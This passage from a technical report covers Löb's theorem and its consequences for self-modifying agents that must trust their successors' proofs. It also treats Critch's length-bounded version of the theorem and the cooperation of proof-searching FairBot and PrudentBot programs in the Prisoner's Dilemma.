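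The sequence of systems never ends, but each system is weaker than the one before, and a consistency proof covers only safety claims of the form "no number has property P". T₀ also can't prove that every later agent will be able to approve a successor. If it could, it would also prove that ZFC is consistent. ZFC proves everything that T₀ does, so ZFC would then prove its own consistency, which is impossible if ZFC is consistent.

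The other construction, parametric polymorphism, lets parent and successor use the same system. It adds to PA a symbol κ for an unspecified number, with an axiom for each formula φ:

If this system proves φ(κ), and κ > 0, then φ(κ − 1).

These axioms are trivially true if κ is 0, so all theorems hold for κ = 0. That makes the axioms true for κ = 1, and so on for every number. Each agent acts only on a proof that its action is safe for the next κ steps. The parent knows that its successor will have such a proof, and can use the axiom to infer that the successor's action is safe for κ − 1 steps. Adding the parent's own step gives κ steps. Because κ is arbitrary, the proof covers every finite period.

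This works for goals such as "never delete the file" but not for "press the button eventually". The button goal becomes "someone presses the button within κ steps", and a theorem about κ has to hold for κ = 0, when there is no time to press it.

An agent that can trust its successors' proofs may still put off an important task forever. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) discusses an agent whose goal is for a button to be pressed at some point. The agent reasons that its next version will either press the button or wait, and that it will wait only if it has a proof that someone presses the button later. If such proofs are reliable, the button gets pressed either way, so the agent waits. Every later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses it. But without trust in proofs, the agent can't justify even some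 obviously safe changes to itself. The paper does show that, under certain assumptions about the outside world, its agent can justify minor modifications.

### Reflection in a theorem prover

Fallenstein and Kumar tried to implement this kind of trust in HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). They distinguished "outer HOL", the logic that HOL4 itself uses, from "inner HOL", a description of the same logic as a mathematical object inside outer HOL. They wanted outer HOL to prove statements of the form "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ".

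Earlier work had established in HOL4 that whatever inner HOL proves is true in all its models. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote about 1,800 lines of code that build one such model and prove that each inner sentence has the same meaning in it as its outer counterpart. If inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true in that model, so φ holds.

Outer HOL can't prove that such a model exists, because it would then prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assume a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an uncountable size that can't be reached from smaller sizes by taking power sets or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. Inner HOL can't use this assumption, so outer HOL proves only that a weaker system is reliable. If outer HOL assumes n + 1 such cardinals, it can prove that inner proofs assuming n of them are reliable.

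One example is an operating system that can replace itself with an updated version. If the part that checks proofs never changes, someone has to establish its reliability only once. If updates can change that part too, each version has to trust the proofs that later versions will accept.

Fallenstein and Kumar handle this with model polymorphism, a countdown similar to κ that they take from a report MIRI released in January 2015. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. Before installing v, the system requires a proof that, for every t, the existence of t nested cardinals implies Safe(t, v). Trusting that proof requires one more cardinal, but the new version has to be safe for one update fewer, so the two changes cancel. The initial system still needs the assumption that there are t + 1 nested cardinals for every t. This follows from the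 existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a stronger assumption that set theorists use.

Fallenstein and Kumar's implementation proves these statements of trust, but they left building a self-modifying system for later. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the most important difficulty that hadn't been foreseen from the theory came from HOL's polymorphism, which lets one symbol apply to many types of object.

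### Changing what permits an action

We can also keep the proof system and change what the agent needs to act. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine whose assistant searches for proofs in the same system. When the assistant reports a proof of φ, the machine learns □φ but can't infer φ, so it has to check the whole proof itself, however long it is. The obvious remedy is to let the machine act on a proof of □φ as if it were a proof of φ. If the system is PA, this saves work but allows no new actions in principle, because PA is sound and so proves φ whenever it proves □φ.

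In some cases, the machine seems to have good enough grounds to act but still can't. For example, let φ be ¬□⊥. PA proves φ ∨ □φ, because φ is true at every world except world 0, and □φ is true at world 0. A proof of either φ or □φ would permit the action, but PA proves neither.

The machine may also prove that, for every n, PA proves A(n), without being able to prove that A(n) holds for every n. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether some system could always make this inference about its own proofs, going from "I prove A(n) for every n" to "A(n) holds for every n". Weaver shows that no consistent system containing PA can, if a program can list its axioms. Let A(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in this system". The system can prove that every A(n) is provable. If n codes no such proof, a calculation confirms this, and if n does code one, the system proves everything, including A(n).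 The inference would then give a proof of the system's own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

Weaver instead adds a predicate "assertible", for sentences that we have a perfect rational justification to assert. In the new system, A implies that A is assertible, but the reverse inference is not generally valid. An agent therefore can't generally move from "it is assertible that this action is safe" to "this action is safe". It also has to give up the law of excluded middle for sentences about assertibility. However, the new rules settle both of the cases above, and the system proves that all its own theorems are assertible and that its consistency is assertible. If its arithmetical axioms are true, it never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible, so an agent could act on assertibility without being misled about arithmetic.

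### Dropping D3

The proof of Löb's theorem needs a self-referential sentence and the conditions D1, D2 and D3. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) drops D3. In a logic of belief, D3 means that an agent that believes φ also believes that it believes φ. Many standard logics of knowledge include a similar principle, together with Kφ → φ, where K means "the agent knows". If such a logic also allows self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem implies that the agent knows everything.

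In Ahrenbach's two logics, knowledge is still true and beliefs are still consistent, but an agent can know or believe something without knowing or believing that it does. This blocks line 5 of the ten-line proof. It also removes the argument by which FairBots cooperate, and Ahrenbach leaves open whether agents using these logics would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Dropping D3 doesn't rescue the logic of knowledge, however. Take a sentence φ that is equivalent to ¬Kφ:

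1. Kφ → φ, because knowledge is true.
2. Kφ → ¬Kφ, from line 1 and the definition of φ.
3. ¬Kφ, from line 2.
4. φ, from line 3 and the definition of φ.
5. Kφ, by necessitation, which contradicts line 3.

Richard Montague published a general result of this kind in 1963. Ahrenbach's test for a safe logic checks only whether the conditions for Löb's theorem all hold, so it doesn't detect this contradiction.

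The belief operator on its own avoids the problem. Its basic laws are those of KD, which some Rosser predicates obey. These laws ensure only that beliefs don't contradict each other, so a parent still can't infer that an action is safe from its successor's belief that it is. An agent that searches for ordinary proofs in PA can't avoid the problem this way, because D3 is a theorem about those proofs.

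### Does the parent need a proof?

People rely on arithmetic without proving in PA that PA is sound, and an agent may be able to do the same. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that any agent that acts on conclusions from a logic L must already believe, outside L, that L is sound. This belief applies to every proof in L, no matter who found it, so the agent can also trust its successor's proofs in L.

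But this belief now affects what the agent does, so to predict its behavior we have to describe it as using L plus the belief that L is sound. The agent can approve a successor that uses L alone, but approving one that also uses the belief, as the agent itself does, requires trust in the larger system. The same problem then arises for that system.

Informal trust may be good enough for a few changes, but it is harder to defend for an agent that rewrites itself a billion times. If each rewrite independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of a serious error, the chance of at least one such error would be about 63%. Formal proofs could make the risk at each step much smaller, but they can't remove the need to trust some proof system without a proof that it is reliable.

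### How much the obstacle matters

Demski and colleagues describe the obstacle as serious for agents that must prove their actions meet some criterion. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that maximizes expected utility can build a successor because it expects good results, without proving that the successor is sound.

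Demski and colleagues sketch proofs that, under certain conditions, agents using updateless decision theory never strictly prefer to modify themselves. The easiest case is an agent that chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. The proof for this case assumes only that the payoff depends on outward behavior, but such an agent makes no separate later decisions that it would need to trust.

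For an agent that chooses each response separately, the most developed version of the theorem needs five assumptions. One is that a self-modification changes only one response. Another is that the agent estimates the value of its best future action at least as highly as it would if it already knew which action that was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They consider the assumption too strong and think a realistic theorem would have to cover agents uncertain about the results of their own computations. Probabilistic reasoning thus removes the Löbian obstacle, but the original question of self-trust remains largely open.

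Another approach is to keep the proof checker fixed. In 2026 Amin described systems in which a language model proposes modifications, along with proofs that they preserve the required properties, and a small, fixed program checks the proofs. The system never has to prove that its checker is reliable, because its designers decide whether to trust the checker. Everything else can change substantially, but switching to a better checker, or one with stronger axioms, still requires outside approval.

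## Löb's theorem when proofs have a length limit

A FairBot that runs on a real computer has to limit its search for proofs. FairBotₖ cooperates exactly when it finds a proof, at most k symbols long, that its opponent cooperates, and □ₖφ means that φ has a proof of at most k symbols. The limit is on symbols instead of lines because a three-line proof can contain a line too long for any computer to store.

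Andrew Critch, a researcher at MIRI, wondered in a blog post, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3*, whether Löb's theorem has any consequences for such programs. Some things are possible only with infinite resources. For example, only an infinite set can be the same size as one of its proper subsets. FairBot's cooperation with its copy might also require infinite resources. Critch later proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches, but even stating a true version takes some care.

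### The obvious version is false

If we simply put a limit on the box, Löb's theorem becomes "if PA ⊢ □ₖφ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ". For a fixed k, however, PA proves □ₖφ → φ for every sentence φ, true or false:

- If φ has a proof of at most k symbols, PA proves φ, and so it proves that anything implies φ.
- If φ has no such proof, PA can go through all the strings of at most k symbols and verify that none of them is a proof of φ. This proves ¬□ₖφ, which implies □ₖφ → φ.

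Löb's theorem fails if we simply replace □P with □ₖP, which says that P has a PA proof of at most k symbols. For any fixed k, PA proves □ₖ⊥ → ⊥ but not ⊥. It proves the implication because a proof in PA can go through every string of at most k symbols and show that none is a proof of ⊥. This check is finite but can be enormous, since with 20 different symbols there are about 10¹³⁰ strings of length 100.

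The earlier argument for FairBot's cooperation also fails. As Critch's post points out, PA can prove that FairBotₖ would cooperate if there were a short proof of cooperation, but Löb's theorem applies only if PA can prove the same for a proof of any length.

The fixed-point theorem doesn't help either. Let p be "FairBotₖ cooperates with its copy", so p satisfies the equation p ↔ □ₖp. ⊥ solves this equation only when proofs have a length limit, because PA then refutes both ⊥ and □ₖ⊥. Once k is large enough for a proof of ⊤, ⊤ is a solution too, so the equation allows both cooperation and defection.

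The chain of worlds doesn't help either. For a fixed k, PA either proves or refutes □ₖφ, so this sentence would have the same truth value at every world. For instance, □ₖ⊥ would be false even at world 0, where every sentence □φ without a length limit is true.

### What each step costs

The derivability conditions still hold if we keep track of lengths. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* gives these versions:

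| Condition | Version with lengths |
|---|---|
| D1 | If φ has a proof of at most k symbols, then □ₖφ has a proof of at most E(k) symbols |
| D2 | □ₘ(φ → ψ) → (□ₙφ → □ᵣψ), where r = m + n + c |
| D3 | □ₖφ → □ₑ□ₖφ, where e = E(k) |

In D2, the constant c is the length that the extra modus ponens step adds to the proof. It is the same for all sentences because Critch's proof system allows abbreviations, so a long φ or ψ doesn't have to be written out in full again.

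The proof expansion function E measures how much longer a proof becomes when we turn it into a proof that the original proof exists. Critch expected E(k) to be roughly proportional to k in practical theorem provers, since checking a line of a proof mostly involves comparing strings. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, for PA with two extra symbols for the actions. About 96,000 of the 159,000 lines in their Lean formalization went into proving this bound.

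GL has a single box, so a derivation can apply D2 and D3 any number of times and the box stays the same. When each box has a length limit, every application produces a box with a higher limit. Even if φ → ψ and φ both have proofs of at most k symbols, the resulting proof of ψ may be longer than k symbols. To apply a GL derivation to a limited agent, we therefore have to add up these increases in length and check that the final proof is short enough for the agent to find.

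Particular cases of a general theorem have short proofs. Suppose PA proves "φ(k) for every k" in N symbols. To prove φ(k) for one particular k, we add a line that substitutes k into the general statement. The resulting proof has about 2N + log k symbols, because a number k has about log k binary digits. For example, a limit of one million takes 20 binary digits to write.

### Critch's theorem

Critch's theorem concerns a whole family of sentences p(1), p(2), p(3), ..., with a different limit for each. Let f be a computable function, and suppose PA proves this as one general statement:

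For every k, □ₜp(k) → p(k), where t = f(k).

If f grows fast enough, there is a number k̂ such that PA proves "p(k) for every k > k̂".

"Fast enough" means that, for every constant C, f(k) eventually exceeds every fixed multiple of E(C log k). If E is a polynomial of degree 16, E(C log k) grows like (log k)¹⁶, so f(k) = k is fast enough. If E(k) were 2ᵏ, E(C log k) would be k^C, and f(k) = k would be too slow. A polynomial bound on E is therefore useful even if its degree is high.

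When FairBotₖ plays against a copy of itself, p(k) is the statement that both cooperate, f(k) is k, and the theorem's assumption follows from FairBotₖ's definition. The theorem then implies that both cooperate for every large enough k.

Critch published the result in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (*Journal of Symbolic Logic*, 2019) and presented it as applying to real systems such as theorem provers and formal verification software.

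The proof follows the ten-line proof of Löb's theorem. For each k, we need two limits below t = f(k), a small one s and a middle one m. We choose them so that s outgrows log k, m outgrows E(s), and t outgrows m. For example, if E(k) is k¹⁶ and f(k) is k, we can use s = (log k)² and m = √k. PA then proves each of these lines, either for every k or for every large enough k:

1. ψ(k) ↔ (□ₛψ(k) → p(k)), by a version of the diagonal lemma for formulas with a free variable.
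2. □ᵣ(ψ(k) → (□ₛψ(k) → p(k))), where r is a fixed multiple of log k. A single proof of line 1 covers every k, so each case is cheap.
3. □ₛψ(k) → (□ₘ□ₛψ(k) → □ₜp(k)), by D2 twice. The combined proof has about r + s + m symbols, which is less than t for large k.
4. □ₛψ(k) → □ₘ□ₛψ(k), by D3, because E(s) is less than m for large k.
5. □ₛψ(k) → □ₜp(k), from lines 3 and 4.
6. □ₛψ(k) → p(k), from line 5 and the assumption.
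7. ψ(k), from lines 1 and 6.
8. □ₛψ(k), because a single proof of line 7 covers every large k. Each case needs only about log k symbols, which is less than s for large k.
9. p(k), from lines 6 and 8.

### Why one proof has to cover every k

The theorem would be false if PA only had to prove the assumption separately for each k. PA can always do that, whatever p(k) is, by checking finitely many possible proofs. For example, when p(k) is ⊥, PA proves □ₖ⊥ → ⊥ for each k, but it doesn't prove "for every k, □ₖ⊥ → ⊥", which is equivalent to PA's consistency. Critch's theorem with f(k) = k then becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If PA proved its own consistency, it would prove "⊥ for every k > k̂" and so be inconsistent.

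The proof can fail if we run it for a single k. Line 8 needs a proof of ψ(k) with at most s symbols, but our proof of ψ(k) includes a proof of the assumption. If we prove the assumption by checking every string of up to t symbols, that proof alone is far longer than s symbols.

A single proof that covers every k has a fixed length N. The limit s grows with k, so it eventually exceeds N plus the number of extra symbols needed to write k. Line 2 relies on the same fact.

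An agent also needs the final proof to be short enough for its search to find. This follows in the same way, because PA has a single proof of "p(k) for every k > k̂". The length of the proof of each p(k) therefore grows only with log k and is eventually less than k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues state the theorem in this form.

### Could the threshold be infinite?

In *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, Stevens (2016) accepted that the theorem might be true but questioned its use for real programs. PA's axioms hold for the ordinary numbers, but they also hold in structures that contain "nonstandard" numbers larger than all the ordinary ones. Some nonstandard numbers encode objects that count as proofs in such a structure, although we would see them as having infinitely many steps. A program that reasons in PA can't determine which structure it is in. Stevens argued that k̂ might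 therefore be nonstandard, in which case two FairBots would need infinitely many steps to find their proof.

This objection doesn't work against the theorem as Critch states it, which is that for some ordinary number k̂, PA proves a certain sentence containing k̂ written out in digits. FairBotₖ also doesn't have to determine which structure it is in. It goes through finite strings of symbols, and any proof that PA has is one of these strings. The same doubt about the theory in which we prove Critch's theorem would apply to every proof that some number exists.

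Nonstandard numbers do matter to another part of the argument. Lines 3, 4 and 8 hold "for large k", and PA has to prove all three. PA must therefore prove that the proof lengths stay below the limits from some point on; it isn't enough for this to be true. The 2016 paper requires only that f is computable and in fact grows fast enough, and a simple example shows that this condition is too weak.

Let f(k) be k if PA has no proof of ⊥ with at most k symbols, and 0 otherwise. PA is consistent, so f(k) is always k, and f certainly grows fast enough. Now let p(k) be ⊥. The assumption says that, for every k, PA has no proof of ⊥ with at most f(k) symbols. PA can prove this by considering two cases:

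- If PA has no proof of ⊥ with at most k symbols, then f(k) is k, so the claim holds.
- Otherwise f(k) is 0, and no proof has 0 symbols.

The theorem would then imply that PA proves ⊥, which is false. The proof fails at line 3, where PA would have to show that f(k) eventually stays above the required proof lengths. To do that, PA would have to show that f(k) isn't 0 for large k, and hence that PA is consistent.

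This f has the same values as the identity function, for which the theorem is true, so whether the theorem holds depends on how we define f in PA. Kreisel's examples showed the same about provability formulas.

Levine reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, found a gap in the published proof while checking a list of open problems. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July 2026. Levine also refers to the "internal domination" that the theorem requires, which, given how the proof works, presumably means that PA itself must prove that f outgrows the costs.

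This condition bears on Stevens's objection. In the example, f drops to 0 only in structures where PA seems to be inconsistent, and only at a nonstandard number. If PA proved only that the costs stay below the limits from some point on, that point could be nonstandard in some structures. But if PA proves it from a specific number on, that number is standard, and so is k̂. For f(k) = k and a polynomial E, PA can prove the inequalities by elementary arithmetic, so the result about FairBotₖ still holds after the correction. Duclaux and colleagues have checked this case of the theorem in Lean, using the polynomial bound they proved.

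### Why nobody knows a usable threshold

k̂ is an ordinary number, but it could still be far too large for a real program. Critch's proof shows that k̂ exists, but to calculate it we would need the length of the general proof, the constant in D2 and a precise bound on E.

The size of E strongly affects how large k must be for the argument to work. As a rough example, suppose E(k) were exactly k¹⁶. With s = (log₂ k)² and m = √k, line 4 needs (log₂ k)³² < √k, which holds for all k above about 2 × 10¹⁷⁷. Better choices of s and m would lower this threshold. But s must be larger than log₂ k and E(s) must be smaller than k, so the argument needs at least (log₂ k)¹⁶ < k, which fails for every k from 3 to about 3.5 × 10³². These figures describe only what this proof can guarantee. The real threshold could be much lower, because a shorter proof may exist and k¹⁶ may be far larger than E(k) needs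 to be.

The formal proofs in Lean don't give a number either. Duclaux and colleagues show that PA proves the assumption about FairBotₖ by showing that the assumption is true in every structure that satisfies their axioms. Gödel's completeness theorem then guarantees that a proof exists, but gives no bound on its length.

A solution to Levine's open problem would supply the missing information in a more general form. Suppose PA proves □P → P in at most k symbols, where P is a sentence of length |P| and □P means that P has a PA proof of any length. By Löb's theorem, PA also proves P. The problem is to find the smallest function F such that P always has a proof of at most F(k, |P|) symbols.

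Most of the extra length seems to come from line 9 of the ten-line proof, which turns a proof of ψ, already containing the k-symbol proof of the assumption, into a proof of □ψ. This can increase the length from about k to about E(k). A polynomial bound on E should therefore give a polynomial bound on F, but we would still need the constants. Levine writes that an explicit polynomial bound would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget".

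Levine also proposes two smaller steps. One is to calculate a threshold for FairBotₖ in a specific proof system with a specific coding of formulas. The other is to program a limited search in a weak system, run it on two simple agents, and record the smallest k at which they cooperate. Repeating this with longer agents could show whether the threshold grows polynomially with the length of their code.

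### Proving that a search fails

Critch's theorem helps an agent prove a sentence that would be true if it had a short enough proof. But an agent may also need to prove that another agent's search finds nothing, for example to show that FairBotₖ defects against DefectBot. Without a length limit, PA can't prove this, although PA+1 can. With a limit, PA can always prove it by checking every string within the limit, so the difficulty is the length of the proof.

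The length of a proof that the search fails depends on how long a proof of ¬□ₙ⊥ must be, where ¬□ₙ⊥ says that PA has no proof of ⊥ with at most n symbols. Suppose PA proves that a search for φ with limit k fails. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a proof of ⊥ slightly shorter than k symbols could be extended to a proof of φ within the limit. With a few more lines, PA can therefore prove that no such proof of ⊥ exists. So a proof that the search fails must be at least about as long as the shortest proof of ¬□ₙ⊥ for some n close to k.

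Harvey Friedman (unpublished, 1979) and Pavel Pudlák (1986) showed that a proof of ¬□ₙ⊥ must have at least nᵋ symbols, for some constant ε > 0 and all large n. According to *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018), Pudlák also proved that PA has a proof of ¬□ₙ⊥ whose length is at most a polynomial in n. A proof that checked every string would be far longer, since its length would grow exponentially with n.

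*On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) explains that the shorter proof uses a partial definition of truth. A proof of at most n symbols contains only formulas of at most n symbols, and PA can define truth for those, though not for all its formulas. PA can then show that the axioms are true and each step preserves truth, so no proof of that length ends in ⊥.

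The lower bound comes from a limited version of Gödel's sentence. Let δ be equivalent to ¬□ₙδ, the claim that δ has no proof of at most n symbols. If δ had such a proof, it would be false, so δ is true and its shortest proof has more than n symbols. We can now connect δ to contradictions:

1. Suppose δ had a proof of at most n symbols. By D3, PA would prove □ₙδ in at most E(n) symbols, and hence ¬δ in slightly more. Together with the proof of δ, this would be a contradiction of about E(n) symbols.
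2. So if PA has no contradiction of about E(n) symbols, δ is true. The same argument works for every n, so for a particular n its proof needs only about log n symbols.
3. A proof that PA has no contradiction of about E(n) symbols must therefore have nearly n symbols itself. Otherwise, we could combine it with step 2 to get a proof of δ that is too short.

If E(n) is n¹⁶, this makes ε about 1/16. A smaller E gives a larger ε. In *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016), Pudlák reports an improved lower bound of a constant times n/log² n for proof systems with a rule for naming an object once it has been proved to exist. Some theories with this rule also have an upper bound proportional to n.

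The lower bound implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If PA proved "for every n, ¬□ₙ⊥", it could prove each case in about log n symbols, which for large n is fewer than the nᵋ the bound requires. The length of the proof that FairBotₖ cooperates with its copy grows only with log k, whereas the length of a proof that a search with limit k fails must grow at least as fast as some power of k.

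Proving that a search fails may take a much longer proof if the search uses a stronger system. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) describes Pudlák's conjecture that a theory T has no polynomial-length proofs that T plus the statement "T is consistent" yields no contradiction in a proof of up to n symbols. If this is true of PA, an agent that searches in PA can't find a polynomial-length proof that an opponent's search in PA+1 fails.

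Even when both agents use PA, the proof an agent needs may be too long for it to find if it has the same length limit as its opponent. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program that plays against a copy of itself. The program searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it defects in this game. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If such a proof existed, the program would cooperate, and PA would have proved a false sentence. The search therefore fails and the program defects, but every proof that it defects has more than k symbols.

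This doesn't settle how long proofs of other failures must be. In particular, nobody knows whether PA can prove ¬□ₙ⊥ in about n symbols, which Duclaux and colleagues call the bounded consistency problem. The general lower bound of nᵋ allows such a proof, but the polynomial upper bound doesn't guarantee one. Even a proof of 2n symbols would be too long for an agent whose limit is n.

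## What agents with a proof limit are known to do

Critch's theorem determines the outcome of matches in which an agent cooperates exactly when a proof that it cooperates is found. It doesn't directly help when an agent has to prove that another agent's proof search fails, and the outcomes of some of those matches are still unknown.

### Two FairBots with the same limit

Critch's theorem, with f(k) = k, shows that FairBotₖ cooperates with its copy for every large enough k. The theorem requires a single PA proof that covers all values of k, which exists because FairBotₖ's code differs from one k to another only in the number k itself.

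If two people write their FairBots separately, we let the theorem's sentence p(k) say that both programs cooperate. Each program searches only for a proof that the other cooperates, which is half of p(k), but a few more lines turn a proof of p(k) into a proof of either half. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, leave space for these lines by setting f(k) to half of k, rounded down. If the extra lines take c symbols and the proof of p(k) takes at most k/2, the combined proof fits within the limit once k is at least 2c.

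Around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty discussed the question about identical copies in small groups for about five minutes. Around 95% then predicted that the search would find nothing and the program would defect.

The result doesn't depend on the order in which FairBotₖ tries possible proofs. Searching all strings in alphabetical order takes exponential time, but a program that tried the right proof first would finish almost immediately.

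### Different limits and different programs

When n is far larger than m, FairBotₘ may be unable to prove anything about FairBotₙ, because any such proof has to specify n, and this alone may take more than m symbols. Critch solves this by letting an agent's proof limit grow with the length of its opponent's code.

Let G be an increasing function that sets the extra allowance, and let |X| be the length of X's code. A family of agents A₁, A₂, A₃, ... is G-fair if PA proves the following for every k and every opponent X:

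If "X cooperates with Aₖ" has a proof of at most k + G(|X|) symbols, then Aₖ cooperates with X.

A FairBot with a proof limit of k + G(|X|) is G-fair. CooperateBot is also G-fair, because the definition doesn't restrict what an agent does when there is no proof within that limit that its opponent cooperates.

Critch proved that for any two G-fair families A and B, there is a number r such that Aₘ and Bₙ cooperate with each other whenever m and n are both greater than r. To see why, let p(k) be "for all m and n greater than k, Aₘ and Bₙ cooperate with each other", and reason in PA:

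1. Suppose p(k) has a proof of at most k/2 symbols, and take any m and n greater than k.
2. Substituting m and n into p(k) gives a proof that Bₙ cooperates with Aₘ. It has at most about k/2 + c(log m + log n) symbols, for some constant c.
3. Aₘ's limit is m + G(|Bₙ|). For large k, m is greater than k/2 + c log m. If G grows fast enough, G(|Bₙ|) is greater than c log n, because Bₙ's code contains n and so has at least about log n symbols.
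4. The proof therefore fits within Aₘ's limit, so Aₘ cooperates. By the same reasoning, Bₙ cooperates too, so p(k) is true.

Critch's theorem with f(k) = k/2 then implies that p(k) holds for every large enough k. The argument requires the earlier condition on the proof expansion function E, and G must grow faster than any fixed multiple of its input.

Levine mentions a "repaired cooperation argument" but doesn't say what the repair was. The steps above suggest that PA must at least be able to prove that G grows fast enough, because it has to carry out step 3 itself. This requirement matches the correction to Critch's theorem.

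Critch's blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* announces the result for FairBots with different limits. It also explains that Critch couldn't simply cite Pudlák's earlier work on proof lengths, because the agents' definitions often refer to the lengths of proofs about those agents. Most of Critch's work went into handling this.

FairBots can also cooperate with programs that don't search for proofs. One such program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. The chance of cooperating outright keeps two of these programs from simulating each other forever. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that the proof-based FairBots and this program cooperate, essentially because playing against it is like playing against a copy of themselves. A slightly modified version of the program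 also cooperates with PrudentBot.

### PrudentBot with a limit

In 2014 Barasz and colleagues wrote that their tools all had equally useful bounded versions, so all their theorems would hold for programs with limited proof searches, given the right parameters. In 2022, however, Critch and colleagues wrote that they were still unsure whether existing results in logic were enough to establish bounded versions of all the modal agents. PrudentBot illustrates the difficulty.

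Suppose PrudentBotₖ uses the limit k for both of its searches. To cooperate with FairBotₖ, it must find a proof of at most k symbols that FairBotₖ defects against DefectBot. FairBotₖ defects against DefectBot because its own search, which also has the limit k, finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PrudentBotₖ therefore needs a proof of at most k symbols that a search with limit k fails. Whether PA has a proof that short depends on the bounded consistency problem.

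Duclaux and colleagues worked out how PrudentBotₖ plays against 14 programs, depending on whether proofs of failure fit within the limit. If they don't fit, PrudentBotₖ defects against all 14, including FairBotₖ and its own copy, just as DefectBot would. The same happened without a limit when both of PrudentBot's conditions used PA. If the proofs do fit, PrudentBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ and with itself.

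Critch and colleagues listed the existence of a bounded PrudentBot as an open problem. PrudentBotₖ solves this problem only in a weak sense, because nobody knows whether it cooperates with any agent.

We can avoid the problem by giving PrudentBot a much larger limit, K, for its search about DefectBot, while keeping the limit k for the other search. Let K be large enough for a proof that checks every string of up to k symbols. The argument for cooperation with FairBotₖ then goes as follows, reasoning in PA:

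1. Suppose no string of up to k symbols proves that DefectBot cooperates with FairBotₖ. Checking every string then gives a proof, within K symbols, that FairBotₖ's search fails.
2. Suppose some string does prove it. PA also has a short proof that DefectBot defects, so PA is inconsistent, and a few more lines prove that FairBotₖ's search fails. This proof also fits within K symbols.
3. In both cases, PrudentBot finds a proof that FairBotₖ defects against DefectBot, so its cooperation depends only on its other search.
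4. That search and FairBotₖ's search give the same two conditionals as a match between two FairBots. By Critch's theorem, both agents cooperate for large k.

The proof of step 3 covers both cases, so it works in PA without assuming that PA is consistent. By the same reasoning, this PrudentBot cooperates with its copy, because it defects against DefectBot only when its k-symbol search fails. It still defects against CooperateBot, since PA has no proof of any length that CooperateBot defects.

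The larger limit, K, serves the same purpose as PA+1 in the original PrudentBot. K is exponential in k here, though Pudlák's upper bound suggests that a polynomial would be enough. But no fixed K works against every FairBot. If FairBotₘ has a limit m far above K, the lower bound on proofs of ¬□ₙ⊥ implies that PrudentBot can't prove within K symbols that FairBotₘ's search fails, so both agents defect.

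### Searching for defection, and for conditionals

Critch and colleagues' name for FairBotₖ is DUPOC(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". They compare it with CUPOD(k), which this report calls CupodBot(k). CupodBot(k) cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent defects.

The size of the limit can change what CupodBot(k) does even against DefectBot. With k = 10, it cooperates, because no proof that DefectBot defects fits in 10 symbols. With k = 10⁹, it defects, because a billion symbols, or around 200,000 pages, is more than enough for the proof in any reasonable system.

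Two copies of CupodBot(k) defect against each other for large k, by the same argument that makes two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate. They do so even though CupodBot(k) seems more generous than FairBotₖ, which never lets anyone exploit it. CupodBot(k) defects only after proving that its opponent defects, so it never exploits anyone.

Critch and colleagues also define two agents that search for conditionals:

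- CIMCIC(k) cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", and otherwise defects.
- DIMCID(k) defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates.

Two CIMCIC agents can both cooperate even though each is willing to cooperate only if the other does. A proof that both cooperate can be extended in a few lines to a proof of the conditional each is looking for. By Critch's theorem, CIMCIC(k) therefore cooperates with its copy and with FairBotₖ for large k. Similarly, DIMCID(k) and its copy both defect, as do DIMCID(k) and CupodBot(k).

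These results don't require certainty about the opponent's action. Suppose each agent looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and cooperates with probability q if it finds one. For large k and q of at least 0.5, each agent fails to cooperate with probability at most 1 − q, so both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1. If q is 0.99, both cooperate at least 98% of the time.

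Critch and colleagues left the outcomes of three matches between these agents open: FairBotₖ against CupodBot(k), CupodBot(k) against CIMCIC(k), and FairBotₖ against DIMCID(k). They saw no statement in these matches that a short proof would make true, so they had no obvious way to apply Critch's theorem.

### Swapping cooperation and defection

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when FairBotₖ plays CupodBot(k), FairBotₖ defects and CupodBot(k) cooperates. The programs are mirror images, so we might expect them to take opposite actions. If they do, FairBotₖ must be the one that defects, because it never cooperates with a defector. This argument has a gap because both programs use the same proof checker, which might not treat C and D alike. For example, a proof about cooperation might be slightly longer than the matching proof about defection.

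Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by specifying a proof system that treats the actions symmetrically. It consists of PA with two extra symbols, one for each action, and an axiom stating that one symbol equals 0 and the other equals 1, without specifying which. The system includes this axiom in both orders, so swapping the symbols turns one version into the other.

Swapping the two symbols throughout any proof in this system gives a proof of the swapped sentence with the same number of symbols. PA's own axioms stay the same because they don't contain either symbol. The extra axiom becomes its other version, and every logical step remains valid because the rules don't depend on which symbol they apply to.

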